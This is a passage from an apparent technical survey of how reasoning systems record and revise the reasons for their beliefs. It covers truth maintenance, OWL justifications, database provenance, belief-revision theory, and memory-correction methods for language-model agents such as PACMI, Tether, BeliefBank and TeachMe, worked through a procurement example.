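In a what-if query, the user asks which beliefs would hold under a different set of assumptions. Suppose there is no waiver and the employee asks what would happen if the certificate were revoked. In Doyle's network, the program has to mark "certificate revoked" IN and relabel whatever depends on it. In an ATMS, the program removes N from the assumptions in force, which leaves {I, F}. This contains neither of the order's support sets, so the order doesn't hold. If the employee then asks whether the order would hold with a waiver, the program checks {I, F,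 M}, finds that it contains the support set {M, F}, and answers yes.

The ATMS does this without disturbing its other conclusions. De Kleer complained that earlier systems had no efficient way to change an assumption temporarily or return to a previous state. A programmer could save a snapshot of every label and restore it, but conclusions reached in one snapshot did not carry over easily to another.

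A what-if answer covers only the conclusions that the reasoner has already drawn. De Kleer noted that a rule that failed under the old assumptions may succeed under the new ones, so the reasoner may have to run again to find any missing conclusions. For example, suppose the purchasing assistant would respond to a certificate's revocation by searching for another and finding one. The stored network does not include the result of that future search, so the query would show the order losing its support, even though the assistant would soon restore it.

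### Finding the reasons in an ontology

Some systems compute support sets only when a user asks for them. This is common in tools for OWL, the Web Ontology Language, in which developers define categories and relations as formal statements called axioms. An ontology might contain two axioms: every approved supplier holds a valid certificate, and every holder of a valid certificate is an audited company. Together they imply that every approved supplier is an audited company, although no developer wrote that down.

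Horridge, Parsia and Sattler (2012), in *Extracting Justifications from BioPortal Ontologies*, define an OWL justification as a minimal set of axioms that entails a conclusion, meaning that no proper subset of it also entails that conclusion. An OWL justification therefore corresponds to a support set, not to a single recorded step in a TMS.

The standard method needs only a reasoner that can check whether a given set of axioms entails the conclusion. The program starts with a few axioms that share terms with the conclusion and adds more until the conclusion follows. It then removes axioms until it can't remove another without losing the conclusion.

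To find the remaining justifications, it removes one axiom from the set it has found and searches again, using a tree based on Reiter's work. The purchase order shows how this goes if the four assumptions play the part of removable axioms:

1. The first search finds {N, I, F}, so the tree gets three branches, one for removing each member.
2. Removing F leaves no way to derive the order, so that branch ends with the withdrawal {F}.
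3. With N removed instead, a new search finds {M, F}. Removing M as well ends the branch with {N, M}. Removing F also ends it, but {N, F} isn't minimal because it contains {F}.
4. The branch for I works the same way and gives {I, M}.

The search thus produces the support sets and the smallest withdrawals together.

Horridge and colleagues tested the method on BioPortal, a public collection of biomedical ontologies. They used the 72 ontologies that had at least one conclusion that could be derived but that no developer had stated directly, and gave the program ten minutes per conclusion. It found every justification for every tested conclusion in 65 of the ontologies. One conclusion had 837 justifications. In another ontology, the program had found 1,494 for a single conclusion when time ran out. Two of the seven failures occurred instead because the reasoner took too long over each check.

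In *The Justificatory Structure of the NCBO BioPortal Ontologies*, Bail, Horridge and colleagues examined 35 ontologies from the same collection and found that 25 had conclusions with more than one justification. A developer who wants to remove a wrong conclusion has to break every justification for it, and Bail and colleagues define the smallest repair as a minimal hitting set. The justifications often overlap, which can make the work easier. In the Software Ontology, 318 conclusions had justifications that shared an axiom and had the same form, so a person who understands one justification understands the rest.

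An overlap between justifications can also make a repair more destructive. One axiom in the Experimental Factor Ontology occurred in 510 justifications. Bail and colleagues suggest a forward query that counts the other conclusions that would break if a developer removed an axiom. Their count can be too high because it includes every conclusion with a justification that uses the axiom, even if the conclusion has another justification that doesn't.

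These results come from biomedical ontologies downloaded in 2011, but they suggest that multiple supports are not rare. They don't show how much a developer can do with a list of several hundred sets, or even with one. Other researchers have tested this with people. An OWL justification shows what would be enough to reach a conclusion, but a reasoner may have reached it another way.

### Tracing the result of a database query

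Database researchers ask similar questions about the rows that a query returns, and they call the answers provenance. Suppose the company stores certificates, inspections, waivers and funds in separate tables, and a query lists the suppliers that may receive an order. One supplier appears in the result because of four rows: its certificate (c), its inspection (i), its waiver (w) and the funds (f).

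Why-provenance gives the sets of stored rows that are each enough to produce the result, here {c, i, f} and {w, f}. These sets serve the same purpose as the order's support sets.

Where-provenance identifies the stored cell that the query copied a value from. It is the right kind of provenance to use when the supplier belongs on the list but the budget code beside it is wrong, because the employee can trace the code to a particular cell in the funds table.

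How-provenance also records how the query combined the rows. It uses multiplication for rows that the query needs together and addition for alternatives:

f × (c × i + w) = c × i × f + w × f

The two terms on the right correspond to the two sets in the why-provenance. We can also use the formula to answer what-if queries by replacing each letter with 1 if its row is present and 0 if it is missing. With all four rows present, the value is 2 because there are two ways to derive the result. Without the certificate it is 1, so the supplier stays on the list. Without the funds it is 0. The formula also keeps details that sets lose. If a query used the funds row twice in one derivation, the formula would contain f × f, while the corresponding set would list f only once.

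### Explaining why something is missing

A full answer to "why not?" has to cover every justification for the belief, since all of them must have failed. In Beck's account, a Doyle-style system stores one "spoiler" for each failed justification. The spoiler is a belief that the justification needs to be IN but that is OUT, or the reverse.

Suppose a revocation notice has arrived and no manager has signed a waiver. The order is OUT because the supplier lacks approval. Approval has two justifications. The first fails because the revocation makes "certificate valid" OUT, and the second fails because there is no waiver.

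One spoiler is enough to explain why a justification fails, but not to show how to make it succeed. If the inspection had also failed and the program named only the certificate, the employee would obtain a new one and find the order still blocked. The program can give a more practical answer by listing what each support set lacks. With the certificate revoked and the inspection failed, {N, I, F} lacks N and I, while {M, F} lacks only M, so the quickest remedy is a waiver.

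An ATMS can also distinguish beliefs that currently lack support from those it has ruled out. De Kleer put a belief in the first category if it has no consistent support set, though a later discovery could move it out, and in the second if it can't hold in any consistent set of assumptions, now or later. A user who learns that a belief lacks support may have reason to look for more evidence. If the belief has been ruled out, the user would have to dispute something the system already accepts.

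A database can explain why a result is missing by pointing to the query or to the data. Suppose a query lists suppliers that have a waiver or were inspected in the past year, and a second supplier has no waiver and was last inspected fourteen months ago. An explanation based on the query identifies the date condition as the step that removed the supplier, which helps someone who suspects that the query is wrong. An explanation based on the data describes rows that would put the supplier on the list, such as a newer inspection or a waiver, which helps someone who suspects that the data are incomplete. Endless hypothetical rows could produce the missing result, so explanations based on the data need a limit, such as considering only the smallest additions or only additions to certain tables.

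All of these answers depend on the system having some way to derive the missing statement. At the start, the purchasing network had an entry for "certificate revoked" but no justification for it. If asked why it doesn't believe that the certificate has been revoked, the program can only report that nothing in its record supports a revocation. The procurement specialist might also ask why it doesn't believe that the supplier's new plant passed inspection, for which the network has no entry at all. The reasoner may have looked for an inspection report and found none, had no rule about plants, or never tried to derive an answer. The missing entry doesn't show which of these is the case, and it isn't evidence about whether the plant passed.

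MYCIN could sometimes answer "why not?" better than a TMS because its history tree included the rules it had tried without success. A TMS receives only the steps the reasoner submits, which are normally the ones that worked. A designer can partly make up for this by having the reasoner record its searches as beliefs, for example "the issuer's register listed no revocation on 3 March". The assumption that the certificate is still good would then have a dated reason. The employee could dispute that reason too, perhaps by pointing out that the issuer updates its register only once a quarter.

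## What changes in the system when a belief is challenged?

Suppose an employee reads on the issuer's website that it has revoked the supplier's certificate, and enters "certificate revoked" in the purchasing network as a premise. The employee deletes nothing. The TMS then relabels whatever the new premise could affect:

1. "Certificate revoked" goes IN.
2. "Certificate valid" goes OUT, because its justification needs "certificate revoked" to be OUT.
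3. "Supplier approved" has lost its current support, so the TMS looks for another valid justification. Without a waiver there is none, and the approval goes OUT.
4. "Order may be placed" goes OUT with it.

If a manager has signed a waiver, the TMS finds it at step 3, makes it the approval's new support and stops, because the approval's label hasn't changed. The company may still place the order, but the answer to "why?" is now a manager's signature instead of a certificate and an inspection. An employee who looked only at the order's label would think the report had made no difference.

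The old justifications stay in the network even when they are invalid. If the issuer restores the certificate because it had confused two companies, the employee can remove the new premise. The earlier labels then return, and the reasoner does not have to work out the approval again. *Reason Maintenance and Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1992) also describes designs in which reasons are themselves beliefs, so that people can make every change by adding a reason. In such a system, the employee would add an objection to the mistaken report, and both would remain.

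This process doesn't test whether the report is true, so a false report overturns the order just as a correct one would. Relabelling also changes only the program's beliefs. If the company sent the order yesterday, someone still has to cancel it.

The employee could instead challenge the approval directly by removing every justification for it. This works whatever labels the other beliefs have, but it also removes the approval policy, which in the basic network exists only inside those justifications. The approval would therefore stay OUT even after the supplier obtained a new certificate. The reasoner might also submit the same step again the next day, because nobody specified what was wrong with it.

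### Rejecting only the conclusion

People often know that a conclusion is wrong before they know why. A manager who unpacks a delivery with dangerous wiring might say only that the supplier should not have approval. The reasoner then adds an entry for the contradiction between the approval and the manager's objection, which goes IN when both are IN.

Doyle's method for resolving the conflict is dependency-directed backtracking:

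1. Trace the support for the contradiction and collect the assumptions in it.
2. Sort them by their position in the argument and keep those at the top of the order.
3. Choose one of these as the culprit.
4. Give a new justification to some belief that the culprit needs to be OUT. The culprit then goes OUT, and the contradiction goes with it.

The program also stores a summary of the conflict, so that it avoids the same combination later.

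The program withdraws only assumptions, never premises or justifications. In the original purchasing network, "certificate valid" is the only assumption behind the approval, so the program withdraws it no matter what is wrong with the goods. It does this by adding a justification for "certificate revoked" that cites the passed inspection and the manager's objection. The program then believes that the issuer revoked the certificate, although nobody reported a revocation. If the designer had entered "certificate valid" as a premise too, the program would have nothing to withdraw and would leave the contradiction in place. The designer's choice of what to enter as an assumption therefore limits what a later challenge can change.

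In the four-assumption version of the network, without a waiver, the approval depends on N (the certificate has not been revoked) and I (the inspection passed). The program can now choose which one to withdraw, because withdrawing either assumption alone removes the contradiction.

Logic doesn't determine which fact to withdraw. Doyle illustrates this with two unrelated statements, A and B. Someone who has to stop believing "A and B" can keep either A or B. Each option gives up one statement, and neither remaining set contains the other, so the instruction to lose as little as possible doesn't settle the choice. If the approval policy has its own entry, the company could also keep both facts and give up the policy.

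A program can use rules of thumb to choose which belief to keep. Doyle lists several that philosophers have proposed: keep the belief that is more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable, or from a source with more authority. Preferring the more recent belief is the direct opposite of preferring the longer established one, and other rules conflict in particular cases. If a national agency issued the certificate two years ago and a local contractor inspected the factory last month, the program would keep N based on authority but I based on recency. Many of the rules also leave some pairs of beliefs unranked. For example, the company may not know how probable a revocation is.

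Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that finding a general method to combine such partial rankings into a single good one is a form of the social choice problem, in which a group has to merge its members' preferences into one ranking. Arrow's theorem proves that no method of merging can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. A designer can still pick a method that works well for purchasing, but that method will be a policy for assigning blame, and people may want to dispute it too.

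The manager may know things that would show which reason to doubt. Dangerous wiring casts more doubt on the inspection than on the certificate, but the network has no belief that connects inspections with wiring. A program that asked the manager which reason looked doubtful would do better than one that chose by itself.

### TEIRESIAS and the search for a faulty rule

Davis's *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* describes TEIRESIAS as a program for transferring an expert's knowledge to a system such as MYCIN through a dialogue in a restricted form of English, in which the program asks the expert questions. The expert watches MYCIN handle a case, much as a teacher watches a student, and objects when a conclusion is wrong.

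*Knowledge Acquisition I* (1980), a chapter on TEIRESIAS, returns to a case in which an expert sees that MYCIN has identified the wrong organisms. The expert had earlier found the fault alone, using the explanation commands. This time TEIRESIAS directs the search, working back from the disputed conclusion. If MYCIN drew a conclusion it shouldn't have, TEIRESIAS shows the rule responsible, and the expert decides whether the rule is right. An expert who accepts the rule must doubt one of its conditions, so the search moves to whatever established that condition. If MYCIN missed a conclusion, TEIRESIAS checks why the rules that could have produced it failed. The search ends at a rule that needs changing or a missing rule, and the expert then states the correction.

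TEIRESIAS uses the history of the error to form expectations about the expert's correction. If the expert complained that MYCIN had missed an organism's identity, the new rule should draw a conclusion about identity, and its conditions should hold in the present case. TEIRESIAS uses these expectations to interpret the expert's English and to check that the new rule would fix the original mistake.

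A similar program could show the manager the rule that a valid certificate and a passed inspection are enough for approval. The manager might agree that the certificate is valid and the inspection took place, but reply that the rule should require an inspection of the plant where the supplier made the goods. Dependency-directed backtracking could not make this correction, because it gives up an assumption about one supplier and leaves the rules unchanged. Changing the rule affects every later purchase. TeachMe, a much later system, adapts correction through dialogue to a language model.

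Both works present TEIRESIAS through a worked example, which shows that a dialogue can lead from a wrong conclusion to a repair. A worked example can't show how often experts found the right rule, or how often a rule that fixed one case caused mistakes in others. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1985), in *Representation and Use of Explicit Justifications for Knowledge Base Refinement*, credited the approach with picking up specialists' knowledge in the course of ordinary work and confining the discussion to a small part of the system's knowledge. But they considered it a weakness that TEIRESIAS relied on the expert to explain why a rule had failed, and that the trace contained nothing about where the rule came from.

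Their own prototype stored a justification for each rule, so that the program could propose explanations itself. They tested the idea on the Dipmeter Advisor, which infers geological structures from measurements in a borehole. One of its rules identifies a late fault, a break that occurred after the surrounding rock had compacted, if a certain pattern in the measurements is less than 50 feet long. In the stored justification, the 50-foot limit comes from wells on the Gulf Coast, where the distorted rock beside such a fault was less than 13 feet thick and lay at an angle of less than 75 degrees. Dividing 13 feet by the cosine of 75 degrees gives about 50 feet. The rule doesn't mention the Gulf Coast, because the people who wrote it thought the restriction would rarely matter.

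Suppose a geologist adds a late fault that the program missed because the pattern was 60 feet long. The program classifies the error as a rule whose conditions are too narrow. It then traces the rule's justification downwards, using notes on how each kind of error passes from one belief to the next, and gives the geologist a short list of possible causes to check. The 13-foot or 75-degree figure may be too low, or figures from the Gulf Coast may not apply to this well. But Smith and colleagues had to write this justification by hand, and even for a single rule it contained dozens of beliefs.

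### Should a belief go when its reasons go?

In the purchasing network, withdrawing the belief that the certificate is valid also withdraws the approval, unless something else supports it. This follows from what philosophers call a foundations theory of belief, in which a belief should be held only while there is a satisfactory reason for it. In a coherence theory, a belief can be held as long as it fits with the others. A system that follows a coherence theory keeps as many old beliefs as it can when new information arrives, and it needs no record of the reasons for them.

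The best-known formal version is the AGM theory, which takes its name from Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It usually treats an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences together with everything that follows from them, and defines three kinds of change:

- Expansion adds a sentence, even if the result is contradictory.
- Contraction removes a sentence, along with enough others that it no longer follows from the rest.
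- Revision adds a sentence and keeps the result consistent.

Revision can be built from contraction and expansion. To accept that the certificate is invalid, the agent first contracts by "the certificate is valid" and then expands by adding its denial.

The AGM postulates are conditions that every rational contraction or revision should satisfy. Many different contractions satisfy them, so they don't settle the choice between N and I. Gärdenfors settles this choice by ranking beliefs by how valuable they are to the agent, a ranking he calls epistemic entrenchment. An agent that must give up "A and B" drops whichever of the two is less entrenched, or both if they rank equally. This method requires someone to supply the ranking.

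The ranking can also do some of the work of recorded reasons. Doyle explains how with an example of Gärdenfors's about rain and a hat, and the purchasing case has the same form. Assume the inspection is not in question, so the program believes that the certificate is valid, that the supplier has approval, and that a valid certificate is enough for approval. Now it has to stop believing that the certificate is valid. Consider two further statements:

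- If the supplier has approval, its certificate is valid.
- If the certificate is not valid, the supplier has approval anyway.

When a system removes a challenged belief, it may also have to give up other beliefs that imply it. Suppose a system holds that a supplier's certificate is valid, and from this it derives that the supplier is approved. It also follows that if the supplier is approved, the certificate is valid. Together, the approval and this conditional imply that the certificate is valid, so the system can keep at most one of them after removing that belief. It keeps the one that is more entrenched, meaning the one it is less willing to give up. If the certificate is the only route to approval, the conditional should be more entrenched, and the system drops the approval. If the supplier also has a waiver, the approval should be more entrenched, and it stays.

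Gärdenfors, in *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990), used this example to argue that belief revision can do without stored reasons. He also thought storing reasons was not worth the effort, since "it is intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" and people seldom have to withdraw a justification. Gilbert Harman had objected in 1986 that foundations theories do not fit human psychology. In experiments, people rarely remember why they believe something, and often go on believing it after learning that the original evidence was worthless. Harman also thought it rational to keep a belief until there is a special reason to give it up.

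Doyle answered each of these objections. He accepted that people don't reason like a TMS, but pointed out that they may prefer a program that reasons differently if they do better with its help. He also distinguished recording reasons from requiring a program to drop a belief when the reasons for it no longer hold. A program can keep reasons to use them in explanations and still decide case by case whether to act on them.

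Doyle estimated that when no justification depends on a belief being absent, the time to update a network grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs. When some justifications do depend on a belief being absent, the time can grow exponentially, but so can the time to revise beliefs with a fixed entrenchment ranking. The ranking would also have to change as the agent learned new reasons. Doyle had no exact figure for the computation this would require, but he argued that a ranking containing everything the reasons contain could hardly take much less computation to maintain than the reasons do. People can also supply reasons more easily than rankings. An employee who learns that an approval depends on an inspection can enter exactly that, but would find it much harder to work out how it affects a ranking of all the company's beliefs.

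The ranking also doesn't preserve enough information to recover all the reasons. Gärdenfors discussed a definition from Wolfgang Spohn that counts one belief as a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. When a supplier has both a certificate and a waiver, giving up either leaves the approval in place, so neither counts as a reason for it. The definition also allows circular reasons, as in the warehouse example. It covers only reasons that the agent currently believes, so it excludes the waiver that nobody has signed yet.

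Doyle replied to Harman's point about keeping beliefs that a TMS can copy the behaviour. A designer gives each belief an extra justification that holds unless someone has directly challenged the belief. But in the purchasing network, the employee's report challenges only the certificate, so the approval and the order would both stay IN. The employee would have to notice every consequence and dispute each one separately.

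Foundations theories avoid that burden but depend on a complete record. If the company loses the inspection report and withdraws the premise, the system removes the approval even though the inspection took place. The system can also keep an approval it should remove, if nobody recorded that the approval depended on the inspection.

Doyle, who was not a neutral judge because he had designed the best-known TMS, left open whether one theory could be reduced to the other. *On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later claimed to prove that the two are mathematically equivalent. If that is right, a designer can choose between them based on which kind of information people can supply and understand. Pollock and Gillies, by contrast, argued in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that no account based only on a set of beliefs and their logical relations can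 work, because a proper revision depends on the arguments behind the beliefs. Whichever view is right, stored reasons help people challenge a belief by giving them something specific to dispute.

### Outdated memories in language-model agents

The assistant still believed the Friday review was on after the user mentioned a flight because its memory corrects only what new information contradicts. Such a memory resembles a coherence theory of belief revision, but lacks the entrenchment ranking that determines which beliefs to give up first.

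In their paper on PACMI, Wang and colleagues describe two 2026 tests for outdated memories. STALE tests whether agents recognise that a memory is no longer valid, including whether they can work out what is true now and resist questions that presuppose outdated information. In MemConflict, a memory's validity depends on the question, so an old address correctly answers "where did I live last year?" but not "where do I live?". Both tests concentrate on direct conflicts between old and new information. According to the paper, agents often miss invalid memories, particularly when an update is only implied.

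PACMI extends the problem to memories that depend on the challenged one. It links memories with typed edges, which record that one memory "supports" another or that a later decision "used" it. It has four states instead of IN and OUT.

| State | Meaning | Purchasing example after the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Available for current reasoning | Funds available |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | Supplier approved |
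| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | The decision to place last week's order |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | Certificate valid |

When new evidence arrives, a language model classifies how it relates to each stored memory. The program marks memories that the evidence directly replaces as "superseded", then follows their edges to other memories. It marks those reached by a "supports" edge as "needs verification" and those reached by a "used by" edge as "historical only". These states raise or lower a memory's chance of retrieval, depending on whether the question is about the present or the past. The program never deletes the original text.

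"Needs verification" suits a system that may not have a record of all the reasons for a belief, because the label means the belief should be checked, not that it is unsupported. But PACMI applies the label without first checking for other support. If the supplier also had a waiver, a TMS would leave the approval IN, while PACMI would still mark it for checking.

The test of PACMI had 100 cases, each with six stored memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions: one about the current state, one that assumed the outdated fact was still true, and one about the past. PACMI gave 3 wrong answers out of 300, and the best alternative, modelled on a memory system called A-Mem, gave 29. The whole difference came from the questions that assumed the outdated fact. A method in which a language model rewrote memories in place answered only 42 of the 100 questions about the past correctly, because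 it had overwritten the earlier facts.

Following the edges contributed less than these totals suggest. When Wang and colleagues switched off propagation, errors rose from 3 to 11, which was not a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0574). Switching off the component that checks questions for outdated assumptions raised errors on those questions from 3 to 50 out of 100. Each case had six memories and each answer's context had room for five items, so the new evidence was nearly always in the context and the model could work out the consequences without labels. The result might differ with a larger store.

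The test also made propagation easy, because the researchers supplied the edges instead of having PACMI infer them from text, and every case had the same two-step chain. No case contained a belief that should have survived because a second reason supported it, so the test could not detect a system that withdraws too many beliefs.

### Withdrawing verdicts across the whole store

Wang and colleagues used Tether, the system they propose in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, to study longer chains and larger stores. Their agent publishes software libraries and similar objects, which must first pass verification. Verification uses resources, so the agent has an incentive to rely on its memory of earlier checks. After each conversation, a language model writes records of it. With Tether, the model also lists the exact versions that each verdict depends on.

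Before the agent reads a passing verdict, Tether follows these lists through the whole store. If anything along the way has failed, or has a newer version on record, Tether presents the verdict as unsettled rather than changing it to "failed", because the object might still pass a fresh check. Tether repeats this calculation at every reading instead of saving the result. When the researchers saved the result in the store, the agent published 2.0% of downstream failing objects, up from 0.3%. The model that wrote later records had begun to treat the calculated values as if someone had stated them in a conversation.

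The main test used simulated conversations in which a user reported a failure many sessions after the verdicts that depended on the failed object. With a memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the objects whose failure lay in something they depended on, compared with 0.3% with Tether. Checking everything would have been perfectly safe, but Tether needed 37% fewer checks. Treating every earlier verdict as unsettled after any failure was as safe as Tether but needed 32% more checks.

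The fact memory performed worse on objects further from the failure. The agent published 55% of failing objects one step away and 71% of those three or more steps away. The passages it retrieved usually contained nothing about the failure. When they did, and the agent relied on the stored verdict without a check, it still published 199 of 318 failing objects, so the model often failed to connect the relevant facts even when it had them.

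Tether's results depend on a complete record of dependencies. In the main test, users stated each dependency in the same message that asked for the verdict, and the writing model recorded nearly all of them. When users stated the dependencies in an earlier session, the agent published 9.4% of the downstream failures, and when they stated them afterwards, it published 22.1%. The agent published 1 failing object out of 370 where the recorded chain was complete, and 40 out of 81 where a link was missing. With a weaker language model, which missed more links and more reports of failure, the agent published 30% of the downstream failures even in the main test.

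The way a person reports a problem also affects whether the agent acts on it. When users asked the agent to confirm a failure, it never published the failed object itself. When they mentioned the failure in passing while asking for something else, it did so 11 times out of 205, because the writing model had left the old verdict in place. The same pattern appeared on a larger scale with real security advisories for software written in Go. The agent published none of the affected objects when a user forwarded an advisory and asked for a re-check, but it published about two thirds of the versions the advisory directly covered when the user only mentioned it. This happened with or without Tether, because dependency links can't help when the challenge is never recorded.

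### What a human reviewer would need to see

Tether hides its links from the agent and shows it only that a verdict is unsettled. In a comparison, an alternative withdrew nothing and showed the agent the records each verdict depended on. This saved some checks, but the agent published 2.6% of the downstream failures, compared with 0.3% under Tether, and its prompts were 55% longer. The result fits the finding that the agent often failed to follow a chain of links it had been shown. It is safer for a program to follow the links and give the agent the result.

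The comparison doesn't show that links are harmful in general. Nobody tested withdrawing the verdict while also showing the reason, or tried any version with human readers.

A reviewer who reads "unsettled" can't tell whether a signing key failed three steps away or someone released a newer version of a component while the old one still works. Tether withdrew 9.6% of the passing verdicts on versions that still passed, in every case because a newer version existed. A reviewer who knew that a new release was the cause could decide it was irrelevant and let the old verdict stand.

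For that, the reviewer needs the chain from the object to the item that triggered the withdrawal, the notice that reported the problem, its date and source, and any other grounds for the verdict. The reviewer also needs a way to correct the links. A domain expert may know that a library no longer uses a component, or depends on one nobody mentioned. Tether already stores the links, so a designer could build this view for people without changing what the agent reads. The view would show only the dependencies that the writing model had recorded, so reviewers would still have to find missing ones from their own knowledge or the original conversations.

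## How can people correct what a language model believes?

Seeing the links in an agent's memory would help people correct what the memory contains, but not what the model learned in training, such as the purchasing agent's belief that certain certificates stay valid for three years. A procurement specialist who knows that the limit is now two years can't find a sentence to delete or a justification to dispute, because the belief is only a tendency of the model's parameters to produce certain answers.

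Even establishing what a language model believes is hard. Dalvi Mishra, Tafjord and Clark (2022), in *Towards Teachable Reasoning Systems*, define a model as believing a statement if it answers "yes" when asked whether the statement is true. But a model's answers can conflict. Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, quote a real exchange in which a model agreed that oxygen is colourless and then gave its colour as blue. It also answered that plants produce oxygen, and that the gas plants produce is green. Correcting one of these answers may leave the others unchanged.

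Both groups left the model unchanged and built a layer of English sentences around it. People can read and correct the sentences, and the program uses them when it answers later questions.

### BeliefBank

BeliefBank stores each belief as a sentence with a label, true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence in its answer. The researchers also gave it constraints, such as "if something is a dog, it has a tail", each with a penalty for breaking it. A solver then looks for the labels with the lowest total penalty. Breaking a constraint adds its penalty to the total, and overturning one of the model's answers adds that answer's weight.

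In one case from the study, the model answered that a pine is a plant, a tree and a vertebrate. Suppose these answers have weights of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. One constraint, with a penalty of 0.8, is that a tree is a plant. Two others, with a penalty of 1 each, are that a plant is not a vertebrate and that a vertebrate is not a plant. Keeping all three answers breaks the last two constraints, for a total penalty of 2. Giving up "plant" adds 0.9 for the answer and 0.8 for breaking the first constraint, or 1.7 in total. Giving up "vertebrate" adds only 0.7, so the solver rejects that answer.

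BeliefBank's solver can overturn any belief, whereas Doyle's backtracking withdraws only assumptions. But BeliefBank's constraints aren't justifications, so it doesn't record "a pine is a tree" as the reason for holding "a pine is a plant". A person can see which beliefs clash but can't trace where a belief came from.

BeliefBank also reminds the model of earlier answers by placing three stored beliefs before each new question. The model answered yes when asked whether a swallow has gills, but no when the question came with the reminder that a swallow is not a fish.

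Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. They measured accuracy with F1, a score that falls when a system accepts false statements or misses true ones. The constraints alone raised F1 from 69.3% to 85.8%. Consistency, the share of applicable constraints that the beliefs satisfied, rose from 72.5% to 96.0%.

In a further test, a person corrected all the wrong beliefs in the store, six on average, after the first tenth of the questions. The program then continued without help. By the end, F1 and consistency were each 2 points higher, not counting the gains from the corrected beliefs themselves, because the program had used the constraints to fix other beliefs. Kassner and colleagues call this result preliminary, and it depended on constraints that the researchers had collected and checked by hand.

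Constraints can also spread mistakes. The model correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats catch mice, have tails and share other features with cats. Each of these clues was weak, but together they outweighed a strong rule. The solver could also reverse a person's correction if the program stored it as one more weighted belief, so the designer has to decide whether to allow this.

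### Teaching through an explanation

Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built TeachMe, a system that gives people an argument to correct. It turns each possible answer to a question into a statement and generates premises that would imply it. It then checks whether the model classifies each premise as true, rejects any argument with a premise that fails this check, and chooses the answer with the highest-scoring argument.

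In the main TeachMe example, a user asks whether a magnet can attract a penny. TeachMe answers that it can, because magnets attract magnetic metals and a penny is made of magnetic metal. The user replies that a penny is made of copper. TeachMe accepts this but gives the same answer for a new reason, that magnets attract copper. The first correction exposes a second mistaken belief that the original argument didn't show. The user marks it as false, and TeachMe now answers that a magnet can't attract a penny.

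The memory keeps two sentences from this exchange: a penny is made of copper, and a magnet cannot attract copper. When the user later asks about a copper pan, the program retrieves the second sentence and answers correctly. If the memory had held an entry only for the penny question, the program could have repeated the mistake with the pan.

A user can say that a premise is false or irrelevant, or that an important fact is missing. If TeachMe finds no acceptable argument, it lists the facts it considered, and the user can choose one, supply another, or insist that a fact the model rejected is true. The user can also accept the premises but reject the inference. TeachMe once concluded that migrating animals find their way with GPS satellites, because the animals need to find locations and the satellites can be used for that. Both premises were true, so the user marked the reasoning as bad.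 The procurement specialist's complaint about the inspection of the old plant is the same kind of objection.

A stored correction influences later answers less reliably than a new premise influences a TMS. TeachMe searches its memory for up to five sentences that share words with the question. It gives these to the model as context and also generates arguments that begin with each of them. The model may still reject those arguments, and a correction has no effect if the search doesn't find it. In a test on one set of science questions, the search returned the most relevant fact among its first five results only 51% of the time.

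Eight people from the researchers' own organisation tried TeachMe. The researchers chose 31 science questions that depended on five underlying facts and were difficult for the system. Each person taught it with five of the questions, one for each fact. They took about 19 minutes and made an average of 2.7 corrections per question. TeachMe's score on the 26 questions not used in teaching rose from 38% to 55%.

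Across the eight people, those 26 questions produced 208 answers. Teaching turned 41 of them from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong. Random switching is unlikely to explain this, because each question had four options, so a random switch would correct a wrong answer only one time in three but would always make a right answer wrong. Given TeachMe's starting score, random switches would have lowered that score. The researchers examined some of the 41 improvements and judged that about a fifth rested on bad arguments that happened to reach the right answer.

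One of the seven new mistakes came from a correct fact. A user had taught TeachMe that animals can navigate by magnetic patterns. The program retrieved this fact for a question about which animal uses gills, and changed its answer from salmon to penguins. A new belief in TeachMe can affect any question with similar words, whereas in a TMS it can affect only the beliefs that recorded justifications link to it.

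The trial shows that corrections can help with new questions, but those questions depended on the same five facts as the ones people had used to teach the system. The trial also had no group that typed in facts without seeing an argument, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed. Most of people's actions (61%) added a missing fact or supplied a new one, which they might have managed with less help from an explanation. Only 12% marked a fact as false, and 5% objected to the reasoning.

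### Corrections inside and outside the model

Much stronger models have appeared since 2022, and probably few of them would fail the question about the penny. But designers still keep editable text beside a model that stays the same, as in the agent memories in the previous section. Later research has extended the editable part from separate sentences to graphs of arguments.

Researchers can instead try to correct the model itself. Parameter editing changes some of the numbers inside it so that it answers a particular question differently. In 2022, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues judged that researchers had shown the methods of that time to work only in limited settings, such as fixing a single error, and that these methods could change other answers uncontrollably.

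For the specialist, the main advantage of an edit is that the agent doesn't have to search its memory for the correction. If the agent stores the sentence "these certificates are valid for two years" but fails to retrieve it, the model may still answer three years. A successful edit would remove the old answer from the model itself. But an edit leaves no sentence to read, so a reviewer would need a separate log to learn who made it and why. In TeachMe, by contrast, every correction appears in a list with a link to delete it.

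The two methods can also work together. Dalvi Mishra and colleagues suggested that the model might eventually be retrained on a large collection of corrections. The company would then have to keep the original list, because a correction that later proved wrong would be much harder to remove from the retrained model.

### Disputing the weight of a reason

People often accept every fact in an argument but disagree about how much each one matters. They can't enter such an objection in TeachMe, but they can in the system described in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024). To judge a claim, this system has a language model write arguments for and against it and score each argument between 0 and 1. A fixed formula combines the scores, and the system accepts the claim if the result is above 0.5.

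The purchasing assistant could use this method to judge whether a supplier's goods are safe to order. Suppose the model writes three arguments:

- The supplier passed an inspection (for, 0.8).
- No customer has complained (for, 0.5).
- The inspection covered the old plant, and the goods come from the new one (against, 0.6).

The claim has its own starting value, called the base score, which is 0.5 here. The formula, DF-QuAD, first combines the arguments on each side. If the supporting arguments have strengths s₁, s₂ and so on, their combined strength is

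s = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

The combined strength a of the attacking arguments follows in the same way. A side with no arguments has a combined strength of 0. With base score b, the result is

- b + (1 − b)(s − a) if support is stronger
- b − b(a − s) if attack is stronger
- b if they are equal.

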